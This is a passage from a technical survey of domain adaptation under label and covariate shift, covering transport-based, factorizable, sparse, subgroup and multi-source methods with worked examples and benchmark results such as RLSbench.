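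In *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation*, Chen, Ren and Yan (2025) compute two transport plans, one between individual cases and one between whole classes, and each plan helps determine the other. Earlier methods often detected classes missing from the target domain by averaging the classifier's target predictions, so errors in those predictions passed directly into the class weights. The two plans are meant to reduce this dependence, although both still start from the classifier's predictions.

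Extra classes in the target are harder to handle because they have no labelled examples. Ren, Guo and Yan (2026), in *Locality-aware Private Class Identification for Domain Adaptation with Extreme Label Shift*, use a form of transport that blocks movement between cases with different labels, using predicted labels for the target. Source cases must send all their mass, but target cases can receive unequal amounts. With 100 target images, an even split would give each 1% of the mass. The method assigns an image to an unknown class if it receives less than 0.5%, and to a known class if it receives more than 1%.

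This works if, among target images with the same predicted label, those from known classes are on average closer to the source images with that label than those from unknown classes are. The assumption only compares images within each predicted label, so one known class may shift further between domains than the distance between an unknown class and a different known class. The same procedure can find classes missing from the target if the source and target are swapped, but the user has to know which domain has the additional classes. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (Li, Pu and colleagues, 2026) allows both domains to have additional classes and uses a chi-square divergence instead of transport.

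With missing classes, Ren and colleagues report an average accuracy of 90.2% over three image benchmarks, compared with 77.5% when they trained with the classification loss alone. With extra classes, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on known and unknown classes rose from 77.7% to 82.7%. The method beat the best competitor on Image-CLEF, a benchmark with 12 object categories (84.4% against 81.4%), but was slightly behind on Office-Home (70.4% against 70.7%).

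## Limiting what the shift may touch: factorizable, sparse and subgroup shifts

Location-scale transformations and optimal transport both make assumptions about how the features of a class move. Another group of methods doesn't make such assumptions and instead restricts the importance weight P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y). Some of these methods require the weight to be a product of one factor that depends on the features and one that depends on the class. Others let the weight depend only on the class and a few features, or only on the class and a subgroup, such as the background of a photograph. Because these methods reweight source cases, they generally need the source data to cover the range of cases in the target.

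### Factorizable joint shift

*Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) introduced the assumption that the weight is a product:

P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = h(x) g(y)

The shift is covariate shift if g is constant and label shift if h is constant. Generalized label shift with a sufficient representation is another special case. Doubling h and halving g changes nothing, so only the ratios between the values of g matter.

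Every factorizable shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an outbreak might first make an infection more common, and family doctors might then refer more of the patients who test positive. The second step changes the class frequencies again, so g(y) is generally not the ratio of the target prior to the source prior.

In the binary hospital test, this assumption excludes both reversed coding and the lower cut-off. At the source, the odds of infection are 4 after a positive result and 0.25 after a negative one, a ratio of 16. A factorizable shift multiplies both odds by g(1)/g(0), so their ratio stays at 16. Reversed coding would change the ratio to 1/16, and the lower cut-off would change it to 17.5.

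The class prior, however, remains completely open. Let r(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), the covariate-shift weight. For any positive function g, choose

h(x) = r(x) / Σ_y g(y) P_S(y|x)

The reweighted source then has the feature distribution

Σ_y h(x) g(y) P_S(x, y) = h(x) P_S(x) Σ_y g(y) P_S(y|x) = P_T(x)

So every g reproduces the target features exactly. With 62% positive results, four of the possible solutions are:

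| g(1)/g(0) | Target prior of infection | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 7/3 (label shift) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

A known target prior removes the ambiguity. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* proposes alternating between choosing h to match the target features and g to match the target class frequencies, but does not prove that this converges in general. If there are finitely many feature values and no empty cells, the procedure is iterative proportional fitting, a standard method that converges. For two classes, *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proved that the solution exists and is unique apart from the arbitrary constant.

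If a survey estimates the hospital's prior at 0.50, for instance, the solution has g(1)/g(0) = 0.65. The probability of infection is then 72% after a positive result and 14% after a negative one. Without the factorizable assumption, the probability after a positive result could be anything from 19% to 81%. The lower cut-off gives 73% and 13%, so the assumption would work well here despite being slightly wrong.

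### Fixing the class factor

Another way to restore identifiability is to assume, as Lang and Liu do, that h(x) averages 1 within each source class. Then g(y) equals the ratio of the class priors, and the prior is identifiable if the source classes are linearly independent. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* estimates the prior with the same EM algorithm as under label shift, then adds a covariate shift to remove any remaining mismatch in the features.

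In the earlier test with low, medium and high readings, 30% of the patients in both source classes have medium readings. If the target has 20% low, 45% medium and 35% high readings, label shift can't hold. EM gives an infection prior of 0.69, and the added covariate shift makes medium readings 1.5 times as common in both classes. If this restricted form of factorizable shift holds, an imperfect fit under label shift doesn't harm classification, because h(x) cancels from the class probabilities. However, the data can't confirm that it holds.

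The 2026 paper also extends the theory to numerical labels, such as the size of an insurance claim. Identification is harder for these labels because they can have infinitely many values. In one example, the only feature has two values, and the frequency of one rises from 16% to 40%. EM matched the 40% almost perfectly from three different starting label distributions, but produced three clearly different label distributions. The paper suggests starting from the source label distribution, which is a reasonable default but has no support from the target data.

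### Sparse joint shift

Factorizable shift requires the same function h(x) for every class. That excludes a new virus variant that infects mainly older people, because age then becomes a stronger sign of infection. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, proposed an assumption that allows this. Under sparse joint shift, the class and at most m of the d features may change together in any way, while the other features keep their distribution given those:

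P_T(x_rest | x_I, y) = P_S(x_rest | x_I, y)

Here x_I contains the shifted features and x_rest the others. The importance weight reduces to P_T(x_I, y) / P_S(x_I, y). Label shift is the case with m = 0.

The paper's case study uses records of COVID-19 tests. In the source, 40% of both younger and older people test positive. In the simulated target, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people do. Age is the shifted feature, and the distribution of symptoms given age and infection stays the same.

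Within each age group, this is ordinary label shift. Suppose that a classifier flags 70% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people in both groups. It would then flag 40% of younger and 58% of older people in the target, and the confusion-matrix estimator recovers both rates:

(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.50, (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.80

The weight for infected people is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25 in the younger group and 0.80 / 0.40 = 2 in the older group. A label-shift correction would use the average, about 1.6, for both. Tasche (2023), in *Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, derives the corresponding correction for predicted probabilities:

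P_T(y|x) ∝ [P_T(y|x_I) / P_S(y|x_I)] × P_S(y|x)

This is the usual prior correction, with a separate prior for each value of the shifted features.

### When the remaining features identify the shift

In practice, we usually don't know which features shifted. A wrong explanation could involve a different set J of up to m features, so the features outside both I and J have to separate the classes. Chen and colleagues require the functions

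P_S(x_other, x_(I∪J) = c, Y=y), one for each class y,

to be linearly independent for every such J and every fixed set of values c. Here x_other contains the features outside both sets. If m is more than half of d, the two sets together can cover all the features and leave nothing to tell the classes apart.

Tasche similarly requires a confusion matrix, computed separately for each value of the features in I and J, to be invertible. With two classes, his lemma requires the remaining features to add information about the class beyond what I and J provide. The lemma as stated would let that information be confined to some values of I and J, but his theorem holds only if it is present at essentially all of them. For example, if symptoms revealed infection in older people but not in younger ones, the data would be consistent with any infection rate among the young.

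Sparse joint shift is nested, so if it holds with age as the shifted feature, it also holds with age and sex. Allowing more features to shift therefore makes the assumption safer, but leaves fewer features to identify the classes.

Sometimes the choice between sparse joint shift and covariate shift doesn't matter. Suppose the distribution of symptoms within each age group is the same in the source and the target, which we can check without labels. Tasche proves that if the confusion matrix for each group is also invertible, the two assumptions either both hold or both fail. He suggests using covariate shift in that case because it is easier to handle.

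### Estimating a sparse shift

Chen and colleagues call their method SEES and offer two versions. The version for discrete features tries every set J of m features. For each set, it chooses the weights w_J(x_J, y) that minimize

Σ_K Σ [P_T(x_K, f) − Σ_y w_J(x_J, y) P_S(x_K, f, y)]²

K runs over the sets of 2m features that contain J, f is the prediction of an existing classifier, and the inner sum covers all values of x_K and f. Each K has 2m features so that it can contain both the candidate features and the true ones. For a fixed J, this is a linear regression, but the number of candidate sets grows quickly. With 20 features, there are 20 sets of one feature but 15,504 sets of five.

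The version for continuous features builds the weights from fixed basis functions, such as the features themselves. It maximizes the likelihood of the target features and penalizes weights that depend on many features. (The published formula has a plus sign before the penalty, which would favour more features in a maximization.)

Tasche questions whether a good fit can reveal which features shifted, since covariate shift, for example, always fits the target features exactly. He also points out that the discrete version computes each candidate's mismatch on different combinations of features, so the mismatches are not strictly comparable when the assumption is only approximately true. Nesting is another problem, because if only the class prior has changed and m = 1, each feature on its own gives a perfect fit, and naming one as the cause would be arbitrary.

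In the COVID-19 simulation, SEES correctly identified age. The classifier's accuracy had changed by 15.5 percentage points. SEES estimated the change at 16.7 points, the confusion-matrix estimator at 26.3, and KLIEP, a covariate-shift method, at 1.6. The test favours SEES because the simulated shift satisfies its assumption exactly.

Chen and colleagues also used real shifts between American states and between years. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points:

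| Data | SEES, continuous | SEES, discrete | Confusion-matrix estimator | KLIEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The paper's headline error reduction of up to 66% comes from comparing SEES with KLIEP on the insurance data. Against the confusion-matrix estimator on the same data, the continuous version reduced error by 19%, and the discrete version did slightly worse. In further simulations, the error often grew as more features shifted, and both versions were slightly worse than the confusion-matrix estimator under pure label shift. All these experiments measure how well SEES predicts a classifier's accuracy, not whether retraining with its weights produces a better classifier.

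### Subgroup shift

Sometimes the features of a class change only because its subgroups become more or less common. Let A be the subgroup. Then

P(X|Y) = Σ_a P(A=a|Y) P(X|Y, A=a)

Under subgroup shift, P(X|Y, A) stays fixed, while the frequencies of all combinations of Y and A may change. If A is observed in both domains, this is sparse joint shift with A as the only shifted feature.

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish cows from camels in photographs. The background is green for 90% of the source cows and 40% of the target cows. It is green for 10% of the camels in both domains. All other backgrounds are brown. Cows make up half of the source and 70% of the target.

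| Subgroup | Share of source | Share of target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow, green | 45% | 28% | 0.62 |
| Cow, brown | 5% | 42% | 8.40 |
| Camel, green | 5% | 3% | 0.60 |
| Camel, brown | 45% | 27% | 0.60 |

The only other feature is the animal's outline, which looks like a cow's for 80% of cows and 20% of camels, whatever the background. In the source, the background is so informative that the best classifier ignores the outline and labels every green photograph "cow". This rule is wrong for 10% of source photographs and 45% of target photographs. A label-shift correction based on its predictions would estimate that (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 26% of the target animals are cows, when the true share is 70%.

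Estimating the share of cows separately for each background solves the problem. In the target, 74.2% of green photographs and 56.5% of brown ones have a cow-like outline, so the estimates are

green: (0.742 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.90, brown: (0.565 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.61

Both are correct, and together they give the true prior of 0.70. The best target classifier has an error of 17%. It still labels every photograph with a green background "cow", but it uses the outline when the background is brown.

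The weight of 8.4 is a practical difficulty. In a source sample of 1,000 photographs, only 50 show a cow on a brown background, and these 50 have to represent 42% of the target.

### A subgroup missing from the source

If the source contained no cows on brown backgrounds, the weight for that subgroup would be infinite. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (Ying, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with two classes and two backgrounds. Its main example is Waterbirds, which has 11,788 images of waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. All waterbirds on water are removed from the source. The background A is observed in both domains, and P(X|Y, A) stays the same.

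On land, the source contains both kinds of bird, so ordinary label-shift estimation works as long as the two look different. On water, the source contains only landbirds, while the target is a mixture of landbirds and an unknown group. An anchor region makes it possible to estimate the proportions. This is a set of feature values that occur among landbirds on water but never among waterbirds on water. Every target image from that region must show a landbird, so

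landbird share on water = P_T(region | water) / P_S(region | landbird, water)

Suppose that 20% of source landbirds on water have a short, thick beak that no waterbird has. If 12% of target birds on water have this beak, then landbirds make up 0.12 / 0.20 = 60% of target birds on water. If 5% of waterbirds also had this beak, its target frequency would be 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 14%, and the estimate would wrongly rise to 0.14 / 0.20 = 70%. We can't detect this error from unlabelled target images, because we don't know the missing group's features.

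Once we know the landbird share on water, s, the probability for a single image is

P_T(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − s × P_S(x | landbird, water) / P_T(x | water)

A classifier trained to distinguish source images from target images on water can supply the density ratio without modeling the images themselves. The paper's distribution-matching step estimates only the proportions on land. For water, the paper discusses the anchor condition, but its uniqueness lemma assumes the target share of waterbirds on water is already known.

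Ying and colleagues compared their method with two simple alternatives, one that uses the source probabilities unchanged and one that assumes label shift and ignores the background. On synthetic data with four normally distributed features, their method had higher accuracy and a higher F1 score. Strictly speaking, these data have no anchor region, because a normal distribution is positive everywhere. The missing group becomes relatively rare only far out in one tail, where there are few cases.

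The Waterbirds experiments varied how many images of each remaining subgroup went to the source. When the source gets 70% of the landbirds on water and half of each subgroup photographed on land, waterbirds make up 7% of the source and 36% of the target. The share of waterbirds photographed on water rises from zero in the source to 82% in the target. The method performed best in most settings, especially when the source had many landbirds on water. It could fall behind both alternatives when one of the subgroups photographed on land became very small in either domain. Better image features also helped the simple alternatives considerably, so part of the method's advantage depends on the features. The experiments include no other domain adaptation methods.

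More classes require more anchor regions. With three classes, two backgrounds and one missing subgroup, Ying and colleagues count three anchor assumptions instead of one.

### Hidden subgroups and proxies

If nobody has recorded the subgroup, a related variable may still give some information about it. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (2022) considers a hidden subgroup U with k possible values and a proxy variable W whose distribution depends on U. In this setting, only the subgroup frequencies change between domains.

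Suppose the animal photographs come from wet and dry regions, but the region is unknown. The proxy is whether a source photograph's caption mentions grass, as 80% of captions do for wet regions and 10% do for dry ones. Among source photographs with certain features x, 45% of captions mention grass. The share of these photographs from wet regions is then (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.50.

The proxy also shows how the class depends on the region. Suppose that 36.5% of these photographs show a cow and have a caption that mentions grass, while 13.5% show a cow and have no such caption. Let a be the share of the photographs that show a cow in a wet region, and b the share that show a cow in a dry one. If the caption depends only on the region, then

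0.8a + 0.1b = 0.365, 0.2a + 0.9b = 0.135

The solution is a = 0.45 and b = 0.05. Since half the photographs come from each region, the probability of a cow is 90% in wet regions and 10% in dry ones.

The next step estimates the new subgroup frequencies from the target features. It uses the same matrix inversion as the confusion-matrix estimator, with hidden subgroups in place of classes. The result is a weight w(u) = P_T(U=u) / P_S(U=u) for each subgroup, and the target predictions are

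P_T(y|x) = Σ_u w(u) P_S(u|x) P_S(y|x, u) / Σ_u w(u) P_S(u|x)

If wet regions fall from 50% of the source to 20% of the target, the weights are 0.4 for wet regions and 1.6 for the others. The probability of a cow given x then falls from 50% to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. Neither the proxy nor the label is needed in the target.

The example assumes the caption rates of 80% and 10% are known. When the subgroup is hidden, the method has to estimate these rates from the source data, which requires the proxy's distribution to differ enough across the k subgroups. The matrix relating the subgroups to the features must also be invertible, as with the confusion-matrix estimator.

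Assuming that only the subgroup frequencies change is also stricter than the assumption in the earlier cow example, where the share of cows among photographs with brown backgrounds rose from 10% to 61%. A hidden-subgroup model with only two subgroups, green and brown, would rule out that change because it keeps the class frequencies within each subgroup fixed. Allowing it would require separate subgroups for cows and camels on each background, and a proxy that could distinguish all four.

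## Using several source domains to identify what changed

The methods described so far assume a particular form for the change. Labelled data from several source domains can replace part of that assumption, because they show how the features of each class vary across those domains. A method can then fit the target as another case of the same variation.

### One moving parameter

In the earlier blood-marker example, 70% of target readings had a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, the other 30% had a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 4, and one source hospital left two possible infection priors, 0.30 and 0.70. Suppose now that three hospitals have labelled patients:

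| Hospital | θ | Uninfected: mean, standard deviation | Infected: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10, 2 | 18, 4 |
| B | 1 | 11, 2 | 21, 4 |
| C | 3 | 13, 2 | 27, 4 |

A single parameter θ, perhaps the age of the measuring device, shifts the means to 10 + θ and 18 + 3θ without changing the spreads. The labelled readings show this pattern even if nobody recorded θ. The target data fit θ = 2 with a prior of 0.30. A prior of 0.70 would require uninfected patients to have a standard deviation of 4, which contradicts the pattern in all three hospitals.

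We can also compare the hospitals to see how many directions the classes move in. Here they move in one direction, so two hospitals would be enough if we knew that the means moved along a straight line, and we could use the third as a check. If the spread varied independently of the mean, the classes would move in two directions and we would need at least three hospitals.

### Mixing the source distributions

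Zhang and colleagues (2015) assume that each target class is a linear mixture of the same class in the n source domains:

P_T(X|Y=y) = Σ_i α_iy P_i(X|Y=y), where Σ_i α_iy = 1 for every class y

Suppose an infection has a mild and a severe strain, and the mild one accounts for 20% of infected patients at one source hospital and 60% at another. A target with 50% mild cases has weights of 0.25 on the first hospital and 0.75 on the second. A target with 80% has weights of −0.5 and 1.5, which the method allows as long as the result is a valid distribution. The target can therefore fall outside the range between the two hospitals, but it can differ from them only in the way they differ from each other, which here is the mix of strains.

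To estimate the weights, the method sets β_iy = π(y) α_iy and minimizes the squared MMD between the mixture Σ_i Σ_y β_iy P_i(X|Y=y) and the target features. This is a convex quadratic program with one unknown per source and class, so it avoids the local minima of the location-scale search. Summing β_iy over the sources gives the class prior π(y).

A perfect match identifies the prior and the class distributions if any nonzero combinations of source distributions, each from a different class, are linearly independent. The weights may still be ambiguous. For example, if infected patients have the same feature distribution at two hospitals, any split of the infected-class weight between those hospitals gives the same result.

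The condition fails if mild cases have the same distribution of readings as uninfected patients. Doubling the second hospital's infected distribution and subtracting the first's then gives the uninfected distribution, so the method can't distinguish mild cases from uninfected patients.

The number of sources needed is the number of linearly independent distributions that generate a class, which is two in the strain example. Zhang and colleagues estimate this number from the rank of a matrix of average kernel similarities between sources. In a simulation with three underlying distributions per class, the rank stayed at 3 as they increased the number of sources from three to five. A rank that stops rising as sources are added suggests that the sources capture the ways sources differ from each other, but the target could still change in a new way.

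In 2015, the method combined classifiers from three Office-Caltech domains to label images from the fourth. Average accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 50.5% for one classifier trained on the pooled sources. Most of the gain came from the DSLR images, where accuracy rose from 49.7% to 62.4%. A simpler combination, with one weight per source instead of a separate weight for each class in each source, averaged 54.7%, so the class-specific weights added little.

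### Changes that follow a curve

Linear mixing can't reproduce how the blood marker shifts. An equal mixture of the infected patients at hospitals B and C has the correct mean of 24, but its standard deviation is 5 instead of 4. *Data-Driven Approach to Multiple-Source Domain Adaptation* (Stojanov, Gong and colleagues, 2019) replaces the mixture with a curved surface that has as many dimensions as there are changing parameters.

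The method represents each source's version of a class by its kernel mean embedding. It then applies kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which these embeddings vary after a nonlinear transformation. For the target, it looks for a class prior and class distributions near the surface that together reproduce the features. The identifiability theorem again requires linear independence between classes, now for every pair of points on the surface. It also requires "enough" sources, with no number given.

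A finite set of sources determines the surface only at the observed points. With the Gaussian kernel used here, a new distribution never lies exactly in the span of the old ones, so the theorem's assumption can hold only approximately. The approximation is better when the sources are close together.

Stojanov and colleagues rotated handwritten digits so that the domains differed in one parameter, the angle. Each target had ten source angles, all at least 36 degrees away. Their method distinguished 4 from 9 with 65.8% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for linear mixing and 58.0% for the best alternative. For 1 and 7, its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 76.8% and 77.7%, respectively. The curved model helped, but even a single parameter was hard to track across gaps this large.

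### Learning which mechanisms change

With many features, it is wasteful to treat P(X|Y) as one block if only part of it changes. Zhang and colleagues (2020) learn a graph of the features and the class in which every changing mechanism has its own parameter θ. The parameter is the same for all cases within a domain, and different mechanisms change independently. Consider this graph:

age → disease → fever ← painkillers

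The joint distribution is then

P(age | θ₁) P(disease | age, θ₂) P(painkillers | θ₃) P(fever | disease, painkillers, θ₄)

To find which mechanisms change, the method adds the domain as an extra variable and tests for conditional independence. If fever still depends on the hospital once disease and painkiller use are known, the mechanism for fever has changed. When the direction of an arrow between two variables is unclear, the method chooses the direction that makes their mechanisms change independently. If neither direction does, it merges the two variables.

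Only the mechanisms of the class and its direct effects need adapting. Once we know a patient's age, painkiller use and temperature, θ₁ and θ₃ cancel out of the probability of disease.

The method can make predictions even when the data do not fully identify the parameters. It places a probability distribution over the parameters and averages its predictions over the values that fit the target data. In an example from the paper, a numerical label Y has variance θ_Y and the feature is X = Y + noise, where the noise has variance θ_X. The target features determine only the sum θ_Y + θ_X. Under the gamma distributions that the paper assumes for the two parameters, θ_Y is on average two thirds of the sum, with a standard deviation of 20% of the sum. If X has variance 3, the estimate of θ_Y is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and more target cases would not reduce this uncertainty.

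The method is designed for at least two sources, but no theorem establishes how many are enough. Two sources give only two examples of how each mechanism can vary.

The 2020 results were nevertheless strong. In a WiFi task with 19 locations, the method reached 71% to 85% accuracy when trained on two time periods and tested on a third. Linear mixing reached 36% to 44%, and no alternative exceeded 49%. For digit images, the method was given the graph Y → X instead of learning it. Its accuracy on MNIST-M was 89.9%, against 68.7% for the best competitor, but it was slightly behind on plain MNIST, at 96.6% against 97.9%.

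### Separating hidden factors

Lighting or pose affects thousands of pixels at once, so a graph over individual pixels would be of little use. Latent-variable methods instead assume that an invertible function g generates the image from n hidden variables, X = g(Z), and try to recover Z.

Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, let n_s of the hidden variables change between domains. Each changing variable has a version shared by all domains, which each domain transforms with its own monotonic function. The class depends on these shared versions and on the stable variables, so one classifier can work in every domain once the functions are inverted. The class prior is fixed, so the model covers only conditional shift.

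A model that reproduces the features in every domain provably recovers each changing variable, up to reordering and an invertible transformation of that variable alone. It recovers the stable variables only as a group. Recovering the changing variables individually requires 2n_s + 1 domains, including the unlabelled target, since this step uses no labels.

The factor of two comes from comparing both the slope and the curvature of each variable's log density between domains. These comparisons must be linearly independent. If a variable is normal and only its mean changes between domains, the curvature stays the same, so the condition fails no matter how many domains there are.

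Li, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, need only the slopes. Let q_i(z_i, u) be the log density of the changing variable z_i in domain u, and let hats mark learned variables. The argument has three steps:

1. The true and learned models give the same features, so each true variable is a function of the learned ones.
2. Take the log densities in domain u_j, subtract those in a reference domain u_0, and differentiate by a learned stable variable ẑ_c. The stable variables drop out, which leaves Σ_i [q_i'(z_i, u_j) − q_i'(z_i, u_0)] ∂z_i/∂ẑ_c = 0.
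3. With n_s linearly independent equations of this kind, every ∂z_i/∂ẑ_c must be zero. The true changing variables therefore depend only on the learned changing ones.

This requires n_s + 1 domains, and two are enough for the normally distributed variable whose mean changes. In exchange, the method may return mixtures of the changing variables, such as their sums and differences.

Li and colleagues also drop the monotonic functions and let P(Y) change. Their full model has four groups of hidden variables: those affected by only the domain, only the class, both or neither. Each combination of domain and class counts separately, so three sources with ten classes provide 30 combinations. The theorems cover the hidden variables but not the target prior, which the method has to estimate from predicted labels.

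Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Latent Causal Content for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, assume that a hidden content variable causes the label, rather than the label causing the content. The distribution of the content changes across domains, so P(Y) can change too, but the probability of each label given the content stays the same. This is covariate shift in the hidden space. They recover the content up to scaling and show that the rest of the model is not identifiable, because different causal graphs generate the same data.

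Kong and colleagues ran a simulation with two changing variables, for which the theory required five domains. The correlation between true and learned changing variables was 0.67 with three domains, 0.80 with five and 0.91 with nine, so the theoretical minimum of five did not give full recovery.

On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method reached 93.5% accuracy in 2022, compared with 91.3% for the best competitor. Most of the improvement over using the classification loss alone came from adding a loss term that encourages confident predictions on the target, which raised accuracy from 82.1% to 92.0%. The latent-variable model added the remaining 1.5 points on PACS and contributed 0.4 points on Office-Home.

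### Changes anywhere in the hidden space

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* combines hidden variables with a causal graph. The graph is the same in every domain, but any of its mechanisms can change, and the hidden variables may influence one another. In covariate shift, only the direct causes of the class change. In label shift, only the class's own mechanism changes, and in conditional shift, only its direct effects change. Generalized target shift combines label shift and conditional shift.

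The Markov blanket of the class consists of its parents, its children and its spouses (the other causes of its children). In the disease graph, these are age, fever and painkiller use. Once these variables are known, no other variable helps to predict the class.

Recovering the blanket as a whole is still not enough for adaptation. Suppose only P(Y) has changed. If we know that the blanket consists of effects of Y, we can hold P(blanket|Y) fixed and correct the prior. Otherwise, we may factor the same joint distribution as P(Y|blanket) P(blanket). Both of these factors have changed, and the unlabelled target data don't determine P(Y|blanket).

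The theory therefore separates the three groups and predicts with

P_T(y|x) ∝ P_T(z_ch | y, z_sps) P_T(y | z_pa)

where z_ch, z_sps and z_pa are the children, spouses and parents. An invertible transformation within each group leaves the result unchanged, so the groups need not be recovered more precisely than that. The guarantee has three parts:

1. To recover the blanket, the distribution of the hidden variables must vary across at least 2n + |M| + 1 source domains in linearly independent ways. Here |M| is the number of links in the Markov network, which joins two variables if they remain dependent when all others are known. The class must also affect the blanket in sufficiently varied ways, and the method must choose the network with the fewest links.
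2. To separate the groups, no variable may have an "intimate neighbour" in a different group. This is a neighbour that is also linked to all of the variable's other neighbours.
3. To identify the target, the mechanism for the children must have a small number of changing parameters, as in the curved-surface model, and enough sources to reveal them. The changes must also be linearly independent between classes. If the model then reproduces the distribution of the children given the parents and spouses, both factors in the formula are correct. The proof follows the same steps as the location-scale proof.

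The paper calls the second requirement mild, but the disease graph violates it. Painkiller use is linked to fever, and also to disease, because painkiller use and disease become dependent once the temperature is known. Fever is also linked to disease, so it is an intimate neighbour of painkiller use. Adding a cause of painkiller use, such as chronic pain, and an effect of fever, such as sweating, removes the problem. The graph then has five hidden variables and three links between them, which already requires 14 source domains.

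The second part also proves only that a correct division into groups exists. With a single hidden variable, the Markov network looks the same whether that variable causes the class or results from it. The labelled sources may be enough to distinguish the two cases, for instance by showing which direction gives independent changes, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The accompanying algorithm, GAMA, uses three variational autoencoders, networks that compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct them. It also learns a short list of numbers for each domain to represent the changing parameters. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

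| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.8 | 76.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | – | 87.4 |
| Kong and colleagues | 76.2 | 93.5 |
| GAMA | 77.3 | 93.7 |

The gain of 1.1 points on Office-Home is modest but appears in all four tasks. The gain on PACS is smaller than the usual variation between runs. Removing the autoencoder losses lowered accuracy on Office-Home by only 1.4 points, to 75.9%, out of a total gain of 8.5 points over the source-only classifier. GAMA also used different loss weights for each target domain, which would be hard to choose without target labels.

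### How many domains are enough

For PACS, Kong and colleagues used 64 hidden variables, of which four could change. A model of that size would need the following:

| Theory | What it recovers | Domains required | For this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Each changing variable | 2n_s + 1 | 9 |
| Li and colleagues, basic theorem | The changing variables as a group | n_s + 1 | 5 |
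| General theory | Parents, children and spouses as groups | 2n + \|M\| + 1 | At least 129 |

PACS and Office-Home have four domains each, including the target. The accuracies above therefore show that the models are useful but don't test the guarantees. Li and colleagues make the requirement easier to meet by counting combinations of domain and class.

More domains help only if they differ in relevant ways. Ten hospitals with the same scanner and the same mix of patients provide little more information about possible changes than one hospital does. Collecting labels in many varied places is also expensive, and a user who can afford it might prefer to label some target cases instead.

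Even with many varied sources, the target may change in a way that none of them did. The mild strain from the earlier example, which made half of the infected patients look uninfected, would also cause the one-parameter model to estimate half the true prior, because that estimate would fit the readings perfectly. Another source hospital would reveal the error only if the strain had already reached it. Even then, the model could correct the prior only if mild cases differed at least slightly from uninfected patients.

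## How the methods compare when both shifts are varied

The original experiments on weighted adversarial training, MARS and OSTAR all varied the class priors, but used different datasets, prior shifts and rules for choosing settings. In 2023, Garg and colleagues built RLSbench to compare 13 methods under the same conditions, training over 30,000 models.

### The RLSbench design

RLSbench uses 14 existing datasets. Eleven contain images, one contains online comments that may be toxic, and two contain tables, one for predicting income and one for predicting hospital readmission. The domains within a dataset differ in, for example, the hospital that made a tumour image or the year of a census. Together the datasets give 56 source-target pairs. In roughly a quarter of these, the target is held-out data from the source domain, so P(X|Y) does not change.

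The original datasets have similar class frequencies in their domains. Garg and colleagues therefore resampled the target to change its prior. They left the source alone, on the grounds that a user can often curate the training data but has little control over the target. If π₀ is the target's original prior, the new one is a random draw:

π ~ Dirichlet(α π₀), with α = 10, 3, 1 or 0.5

The drawn class priors average to π₀, and they spread further from it when α is smaller. If two classes are equally common under π₀, one of them makes up more than 90% of the target in about 62% of draws at α = 0.5, but in fewer than 1% of draws at α = 10. There are five severity levels, including the unchanged prior, and two random draws of each give 560 source-target pairs.

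RLSbench is named after relaxed label shift, the assumption that P(X|Y) changes only slightly, but nobody has measured whether its datasets satisfy that assumption. *Addressing Label Shift in Distributed Learning via Entropy Regularization* (2025) uses the same definition but expresses doubt that it holds between the CIFAR-10 photographs and a later re-collection of them, which RLSbench counts among its milder changes. The paper instead altered the test images artificially to control the size of the change.

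Several of the 13 methods are domain-adversarial, including DANN and its conditional version, CDANN. Others use self-training, where a network learns from its own predictions on the target data. FixMatch uses the network to classify a slightly altered target image and, if the prediction is confident, trains the network to give a heavily altered copy the same class. Noisy Student labels the target data with a trained model, trains a new model from scratch on those labels, and repeats. Test-time adaptation adjusts only a few parts of a trained network. BN-adapt recalculates the means and variances the network uses to standardize its internal features, and TENT also adjusts the scale and offset of those features to make the predictions more confident.

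### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training epochs. Choosing them by target accuracy requires target labels, which users don't have in the real problem, so they could not reproduce the resulting scores. Garg and colleagues tuned the learning rate and regularization for the source-only classifier on held-out source data, then kept those values for all methods. They took each method-specific setting from the paper that introduced the method, and stopped each training run where accuracy on held-out source data was best.

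Stopping each run when target accuracy was highest would instead have changed accuracy by about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data. On text, the difference was about 2 points for uncorrected methods and negligible after correction for the class priors. The gap generally widened as the prior shift grew more severe, and it is large enough to reverse many comparisons between methods. The published results for weighted DANN use the best target accuracy of each run, so they are not directly comparable with these.

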